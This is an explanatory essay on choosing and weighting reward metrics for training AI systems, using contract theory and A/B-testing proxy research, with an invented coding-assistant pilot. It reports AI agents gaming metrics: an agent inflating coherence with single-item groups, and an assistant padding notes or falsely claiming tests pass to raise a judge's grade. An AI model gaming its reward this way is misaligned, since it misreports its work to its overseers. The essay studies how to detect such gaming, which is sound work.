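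The proof depends on two strong assumptions: a single model can meet all the requirements with room to spare, and training comes close to the best possible result for every set of weights. The method may also need many rounds, each of which trains a model. With 100 requirements, a usable margin of 0.1 on errors measured from 0 to 1, and 95% confidence, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula gives about 24,000 rounds. That many are enough even in the worst case, so far fewer might do in practice, but they report no experiments.

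A developer can also use their framework to check a finished model on requirements that were not used to train it. For example, the developer could draw 120 new requirements at random and test the model on 35 examples of each. A model that violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 0.1 would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

That guarantee covers only the kinds of requirements the developer thought to include, so a thousand near-copies of the same requirement could still miss something important. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a model needs before it will also meet new ones.

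### What if no model meets every requirement?

A team at Amazon may have run into this problem in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026). They had an AI agent repeatedly change the setup and training of a model that sorted millions of books into a hierarchy of groups, keeping changes that improved a score. The main metric, coherence, was the average similarity of books within a group, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 across the top three levels.

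The agent raised coherence by creating more and smaller groups. Many groups at the deeper levels contained a single book, which made the hierarchy useless. The researchers then limited the number of levels and added a metric for how usable the groups were.

The final three criteria were coherence, genre consistency within each group, and median group size. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three at once, though it raised coherence from 0.348, the result of manual tuning, to 0.735.

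Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict and that more tuning wouldn't have helped. They moved part of the job to a fixed procedure that runs after the model. The conflict is plausible, since smaller groups are naturally more similar. But the agent was still optimizing one main target, and it wasted some of its experiments. For example, it tried training for 100 epochs at least six times, although its instructions said this didn't work. A search designed to meet all three criteria might have succeeded.

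In this case, separate minimums had an advantage over a weighted sum, which always ranks some version first, even if that version is unacceptable on one criterion. Because versions repeatedly failed to meet the minimums, the team could see that it needed to reconsider the design. The experiments used offline measurements, so they don't show which version customers would have preferred.

### Hiding which metric will count

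Another option is to keep the agent uncertain about the weights. For example, Ederer and colleagues studied a scheme that chooses randomly between two bonus formulas. It balances effort only if the worker dislikes risk enough to do some of both tasks as insurance.

The scheme doesn't carry over directly to training, because reinforcement learning normally maximizes average reward. Flipping a coin between the test suite and the grade gives the same average reward as averaging the two scores, so it encourages the same behavior. It also adds noise, since an answer with scores of 1 and 0 would receive either 1 or 0 instead of always receiving 0.5. The only advantage is that the developer computes one score for each answer instead of two.

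A developer who wants balance can reward it openly. Suppose an assistant can produce either an answer that scores 1 on one metric and 0 on another, or an answer that scores 0.5 on both. Both answers average 0.5, but if the developer averages the square roots of the scores instead, the unbalanced answer gets 0.5 and the balanced one gets 0.71. Ederer and colleagues limited their study to linear bonuses partly because people find complicated pay schemes hard to understand, but that concern doesn't apply to a training algorithm, which uses only the final number.

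Hiding the weights might work better on the companies that build AI systems. Ederer and colleagues describe how law schools gamed the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings, for instance by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores. The magazine later said it would reveal less about its method. A company that doesn't know which skills a benchmark will emphasize, and that fears a bad result, has a reason to work on all of them. If it cared only about its average score, hiding the weights would not encourage it to balance its efforts.

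### Separate copies for separate metrics

A developer can also give each metric to a different copy of the model and combine the outputs. One copy of the coding assistant could try to pass the tests while another writes notes for the judge. Neither copy then has to split its effort between the two metrics, but the copy that fixes bugs might have done better if it had also written the notes.

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* proves that combining outputs in this way can produce something new only through at least one of three mechanisms.

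- The combined output is one that no single copy could produce.
- It covers more aspects of the task than the individual outputs do.
- The individual outputs are at the limit of what the model can do, for example with as many invented facts as it can't avoid, while the combined output isn't.

If none of these applies, a single copy with the right reward could have produced the same result. The second mechanism could apply to the coding example, because one output covers fixes and the other covers notes. Even then, the developer gains nothing if one reward could get a single copy to do both.

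### When an extra metric does harm

At r = 2, the best combination of the test suite and the judge's grade gains 0.05 over either one alone. Several mistakes can turn that gain into a loss.

The weights of 0.2 and 0.133 are for metrics with independent errors. If the errors have a correlation above about 0.66 and the developer keeps the same weights, the combination is worse than either metric alone. With a correlation of 1, the surplus falls to 0.058. A developer who knew about the correlation could raise the surplus to 0.085 by lowering the weights, but that is barely better than using one metric.

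The same limit applies to a panel of judges or an ensemble of reward models. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four grades removes only 37.5% of the noise variance, and adding more judges can never remove more than half. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

Taking the lowest grade instead of the average can protect against a trick that fools only one judge. If three judges would otherwise agree and a trick adds three points to one grade, the average rises by one point and the lowest grade doesn't change. If the trick adds three points to all three grades, both the average and the lowest grade rise by three points.

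Suppose the assistant can game the grade but not the test suite. Gaming is 100 times as easy as fixing, and each unit of it raises the grade by 0.1 and reduces the developer's benefit by 0.1. With the same weights, the surplus falls from 0.133 to 0.062, so the developer would do better with the test suite alone. If the gaming were useless but harmless, the surplus would fall by only 0.004. The user ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's rewards may have done similar harm.

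A combination of metrics can do worse than a single metric if its weights assume the wrong task difficulties. Suppose the developer chooses the weights in the belief that notes help with fixes, but the two actually compete for the assistant's effort. The combination then yields 0.074, while the test suite alone yields 0.083. With the correct weights, about 0.24 on the test suite and 0.05 on the grade, the combination would yield 0.090, slightly better than the test suite alone.

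These figures assume that the assistant already writes some notes and can write fewer. If it starts with none, combining the metrics with the wrong weights still scores higher than dropping the grade and making the best use of the test suite alone (0.063 versus 0.05), because the grade provides a second measurement of fixes.

Thiele concludes that the best combination depends on the individual agent's abilities, so weights that suit one version of an assistant may be wrong for the next. Before adding a metric, the developer should check how its errors relate to those of the existing metrics and how the assistant's work changes when the new metric counts toward its score.

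## How can a team measure what it needs and make the choice?

To choose between metrics for training, a team needs to know how much it values each task, how noisy each metric is, how strongly each metric responds to each task, and how training on one task affects all the tasks. It can estimate these with repeated scoring and a few short training runs. The procedure has six steps.

1. Agree on the weight of each task.
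2. Score the same outputs more than once to estimate noise.
3. Compare the scores of outputs that differ on only one task to estimate sensitivities.
4. Run short pilots that each reward one task, and measure every task afterward.
5. Calculate the value of each candidate metric, and check the winner against a trusted measure that costs too much to use all the time.
6. Repeat the measurements as the system's abilities change.

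The calculation in step 5 is adapted from the theory of pay to training. Online platforms have a lot of experience with checks similar to the one described here. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on an AI system, so it is best to treat it as a careful guess about what should work.

### Agreeing on the weights

A weight states how much performance on one task is worth giving up for better performance on another, so a team can't set it by asking people how "important" notes are. The team could instead ask how many points of note quality it would give up to fix one more bug in every hundred. It could also show people pairs of results, one with more fixes and the other with better notes, and adjust the pairs until people have no preference. The answers apply only near the current level of performance. If no improvement in notes could make up for fewer fixes, the team needs a minimum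 score instead of a weight.

Sometimes a team can measure the overall benefit, such as the hours that engineers save, but doesn't know how much each task contributes to it. The team can estimate these contributions by regressing the benefit on measured performance, but the estimates are biased when the measurements are noisy. For example, if one unit of true performance adds 2 units of benefit, and the measurement error has the same variance as true performance, the regression estimate is only 1.

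Zuo avoids this with *instrumental regression*, which uses only the changes in measured performance that come from a known outside cause. In Zuo's model, the cause is the contract. Changing the pay changes the agent's effort but has no effect on the measurement errors, which average out. Suppose a stronger bonus raises measured performance by 1.5 on average and the benefit by 3. Each unit must then be worth 2. With several tasks, the estimate of their values is

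(B′X)⁻¹B′Y,

where each row of B is a contract, the same row of X is the measured performance under it, and Y lists the benefits. The employer has to vary the contract in enough different ways to tell the tasks apart.

Trying out contracts causes losses because most of them aren't the best one. Over T rounds, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of T. Zuo shows that it grows only logarithmically if the employer has two independent measurements of the same effort and the agents differ enough in their abilities. The regression can then use one of the measurements in place of the contract.

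A developer could imitate the first method by training several copies of a model with different reward weights. But Zuo assumes that the benefit depends only on the measured tasks. If changing the reward also made answers longer or taught the model to game the tests, the estimates would be wrong. The second method has a similar weakness, since two grades from the same judge share its biases, so their errors are not independent.

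Neither method measures how difficult the tasks are. In Zuo's model, the employer doesn't need to know their difficulty, because the best payment for each task is a fixed fraction of its value. This works only if the employer can pay for each task separately, which a team choosing between a test suite and an overall grade can't do.

### Measuring noise and sensitivity

A team can estimate a judge's noise by having it grade a few hundred outputs twice. Half the average squared difference between the two grades estimates the noise variance.

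This misses errors that the judge repeats, such as a bias toward a certain style of explanation. To include them, the team would have to get experts to score a sample of outputs on each task. It could then measure how much the judge's grades vary among outputs that the experts consider equally good. This figure will usually be larger and is the better one to use, although the experts' mistakes inflate it slightly.

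To measure how sensitive the grade is to each task, the team can attach the same notes to a working fix and to a broken one, and compare the grades. It can then keep the fix the same and swap good notes for bad ones. If the grades have a noise variance of 0.04, the average difference over a hundred such pairs has a standard error of about 0.03.

The team should also make edits that add no value, such as padding the notes or falsely claiming that all the tests pass, and treat any resulting change in the grade as bias.

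### Measuring difficulty by training

The team makes one copy of the starting model for each task and trains it briefly, giving one unit of reward for each unit of performance on that task. Every copy should have the same penalty for diverging from the reference model. The reward should come from the most trusted measure of the task, which is practical because the run is short. Afterward, the team measures every copy's performance on every task.

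In the Gaussian illustration, training on one task changes performance by one column of the covariance matrix G, divided by the penalty strength λ. The table of gains can therefore replace the covariance matrix in the formula, so the team doesn't need to work out a cost matrix. Large gains on the rewarded task mean that it is easy. Gains on another task mean that the two tasks are complements, and losses mean that they are substitutes.

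If the Gaussian formula describes the system well, training on fixes should help notes about as much as training on notes helps fixes, when both use the same scale. Doubling a small reward should also roughly double the gains. If either check fails badly, the team shouldn't rely on the formula.

With two tasks and two candidate metrics, the team could skip the table of gains and train one copy on each candidate. That takes the same number of runs and also shows any gaming of the metric. The table is more useful when there are many candidates, since two runs are enough to compare any number of metrics that cover two tasks.

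A team may be able to estimate difficulty with less compute, for example by measuring how much performance varies between attempts before training. But Wu and colleagues found that gradient length, which had also seemed like a reasonable shortcut, didn't predict which tasks would gain, so a team should compare any shortcut with at least one pilot.

### A pilot from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant measures fixes by the share of bugs fixed and notes by an expert's score from 0 to 1. The developer values a point on either measure equally, so d = (1, 1). All the numbers here are invented. With λ = 1, the two pilots give these gains in percentage points.

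| Task rewarded | Gain in fixes | Gain in notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 16 | 1.5 |
| Notes | 2.5 | 4 |

In theory, the 1.5 and 2.5 should be equal. If the assistant fixes about 20% of the bugs, the gain in fixes has a standard error of about 1 point even with 3,200 attempts before training and 3,200 after. The difference between the two numbers could easily be due to chance, so the developer uses their average, 2. That gives G = [[0.16, 0.02], [0.02, 0.04]].

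The hidden test suite has sensitivities of (1, 0) and no noise. On edited outputs, the judge's grade rises by 0.3 when a fix works and by 0.6 when notes go from worst to best. The grade's noise variance is 0.04. The developer plans to score 1,000 attempts and guesses that training has to estimate 20 independent directions, so k/n is 0.02.

| | Test suite | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to fixes, notes | 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.6 |
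| d′Gy | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| y′Gy | 0.16 | 0.036 |
| Noise term, kσ²/n | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Predicted gain in fixes, notes (points) | 18, 2 | 15, 7 |
| Share of best possible gain | 84% | 92% |

The last row is (d′Gy)² divided by the sum of y′Gy and the noise term, as a share of d′Gd (0.24). The judge's grade is slightly better, so the developer should choose it over the suite. If the developer can use both metrics, it should, because a mixture with about three times as much weight on the grade as on the suite would achieve 99% on this measure.

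The table changes one estimate at a time to show how wrong each would have to be for the test suite to be the better choice.

| Estimate | Value used | Test suite is better if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on notes, with fixes at 1 | 1 | below 0.82 |
| Grade's sensitivity to fixes | 0.30 | below 0.22 |
| Gain in notes from training on notes | 4 points | below 1.5 points |
| Gain on one task from training on the other | 2 points | below −3.3 or above 7.3 points |
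| Noise variance of the grade | 0.04 | above 0.20 |
| Rise in the grade from extra length | 0 | above about 0.06 |

(The last row is for an answer one standard deviation longer than average but no better, and it assumes that length is unrelated to quality.)

The decision would stay the same even if the developer's noise estimate were off by a factor of five, or if the interaction had the opposite sign. But the test suite is the better choice for a colleague who thinks a point of notes is worth only 0.8 points of fixes, or for anyone who finds that the judge even mildly prefers long answers. Further work on the weights and on padded answers would therefore be more useful than longer pilots.

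Smaller errors can also add up. Neither a weight of 0.9 on notes nor a sensitivity to fixes of 0.25 would change the decision alone, but both together would.

Finally, the developer trains a copy of the model on the winning metric and has experts score the results. The predicted totals differ by only 1.8 points, so confirming the win would take about 6,000 expert-scored attempts per model, the number at which that difference is twice its standard error. A few hundred would reveal a large failure, such as notes that keep getting longer while fixes get worse.

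### What online platforms have learned about proxies

Online platforms test most changes with *A/B tests*, which show a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. A platform usually wants a long-term result, such as people still visiting in six months, which it calls its *north star*. Because this is slow and noisy to measure, platforms often judge changes by a proxy such as clicks, and use past tests to find out which proxies work.

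Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between a change's *measured* effect on the proxy and its *true* effect on the north star. This equals

c / √(1 + noise variance/signal variance),

where c is the correlation between the two true effects, and the signal variance is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between tests. It is the same product of congruence and reliability that gives the chance of ranking two finished models correctly.

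The study covered 307 tests of a recommendation system. In the table, sensitivity is the share of tests in which the metric changed significantly. The agreement score uses only tests in which the metric and the north star both changed significantly. It adds tests where they moved in the same direction and subtracts tests where they moved in opposite directions, with a maximum score of 1.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Agreement score | Proxy quality |
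|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Best combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The weights in the combination depend on the size of the test. Small tests need precise metrics, while large ones can use noisier metrics that follow the north star more closely. This matches the training result, where the congruent metric becomes best as the number of scored attempts grows.

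Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, found the same trade-off among 70 metrics in over 300 experiments. The metrics that changed most often tended to have the weakest correlation with the north star. They searched for *Pareto optimal* combinations of metrics, where raising either sensitivity or correlation would lower the other.

They then tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 later experiments. It changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term version of the north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy did too in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the short-term version. The proxy and the north star never changed significantly in opposite directions in these experiments, and did so in less than 1% of cases in other analyses.

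This is good evidence that a team can use past results to identify a useful proxy, at least for similar changes to the same product. But AI developers will rarely have 300 comparable training runs to learn from.

### Proxies that look better than they are

Past experiments can make a metric look like a better proxy than it is. People who click a lot also tend to keep their subscriptions, whatever the platform does. If one group in a test happens to include more of these people, it will have more clicks and higher retention, and clicks will look like a good proxy even if the change being tested affected neither. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore use a statistical model to separate the true effects from this shared noise.

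*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) warns that the resulting bias can be large even with many experiments if the effects are weak. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) shows that this bias can make a bad proxy look better than a good one. Adding experiments doesn't help unless each one is also larger.

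Their remedy is to split the users in each test into two groups, use one to pick the version that scores better on the proxy, and use the other to measure that version's effect on the north star. On 123 tests at Netflix, they estimated that a new decision rule would have increased gains in the north star by about 33%. Netflix adopted the rule, although the evidence was fairly weak, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

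The coding assistant's developer could make the same mistake by using the same attempts to choose a metric and to check it. If an unusually good attempt happens to get a high mark from both the judge and the experts, the judge will seem more accurate than it is. The developer should check the chosen metric on new bugs.

A team can combine the trusted measure with the proxy instead of saving it for a final check. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) studies decisions in which the trusted measure, or north star, is measurable but noisy, and finds that a weighted average of the proxy and the north star does better than either alone. At Netflix, the proxy was clicks and the north star was plays. Based on 15 tests, the best blend put all the weight on clicks when each group had fewer than about 2 million users. At 5 million users, the median size, it put 52% on clicks and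 48% on plays, and at 25 million, it put about 90% on plays.

A team with a few expert scores could blend them with the judge's grades when comparing two trained models, and give the expert scores more weight as more come in. The exact weights would depend on the team's data.

A proxy can also work well on average but fail for one group. *PROXIMA* (2026) calls a proxy reliable only if it correlates with the long-term outcome, usually leads to the same decision as that outcome would, and does both for every segment of users. For the coding assistant, the segments might be programming languages or kinds of bug.

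### Does a developer escape Schnedler's problem?

Schnedler warns that a manager is likely to be the only one who knows which tasks are difficult, and has reason to misstate it. An employer can sometimes find out by offering a choice of contracts and seeing which one the manager picks, but Schnedler thinks this is hard or even impossible when the employer has to learn the difficulty of several tasks.

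A developer is in a much better position because it can run a test instead of asking. It can copy the model, train the copy on one task, measure the result and delete the copy. This mainly requires computation.

But a pilot measures only how training begins. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, some proxies beat the true reward only at first, so a team that stopped early would have chosen the wrong reward for a long run. Pilots on smaller models are also unreliable. Heineman and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets on small models often differed from the ranking on larger models.

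Evidence from online platforms is more encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

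The exceptions they describe should worry anyone who trains on a judge's grade. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed that used fewer signals of content quality, such as those that detect clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Training on a judge that gives higher grades to flattery or confident claims could also produce early gains that don't last.

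The experts also agreed that a proxy works well only for experiments like those it was based on, and that it goes out of date. One described a platform where activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60 days. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, activity at 7 days will rise but may no longer predict activity at 60 days. A table of gains has the same limits. If it comes from pilots on short bugs, it may mislead a team about large projects, and it may become inaccurate once the assistant learns a new way to get high scores from the judge.

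According to Sigerson and colleagues, validating a proxy requires at least some long experiments, but even a few are very informative. It also matters which experiments a team continues. Platforms tend to stop tests that start badly, so they have little evidence about whether a bad start predicts a bad result. A developer that completes only the runs with promising pilots will have the same gap in its records. Occasionally finishing a run with the metric that narrowly lost would help fill that gap.

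### When to measure again

Zito and colleagues say their company refits its proxy every five or six months. A system in training can change much faster than a platform's users do, so it makes more sense to remeasure once performance has changed by a set amount than at set intervals.

Suppose the coding assistant now fixes 95% of the bugs. In new pilots, training on fixes adds 3 points to fixes instead of 16, training on notes still adds 4 points to notes, and training on either task adds 1 point to the other. If nothing else has changed, the test suite's share of the best possible gain falls from 84% to 59%, while the judge's share stays close to 92%. The suite is now better only when the weight on notes is below 0.56, down from 0.82, so the colleague who preferred the suite at a weight of 0.8 should now agree to use the judge's grade.

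The developer also needs to recheck the judge's sensitivities at the same time. It measured them on the assistant's early outputs, and the assistant may have since learned other ways to raise its grade. Repeating the test with padded answers and false claims takes little work, and in this example a length effect as small as about 0.1 would be enough to make the test suite better than the judge again.
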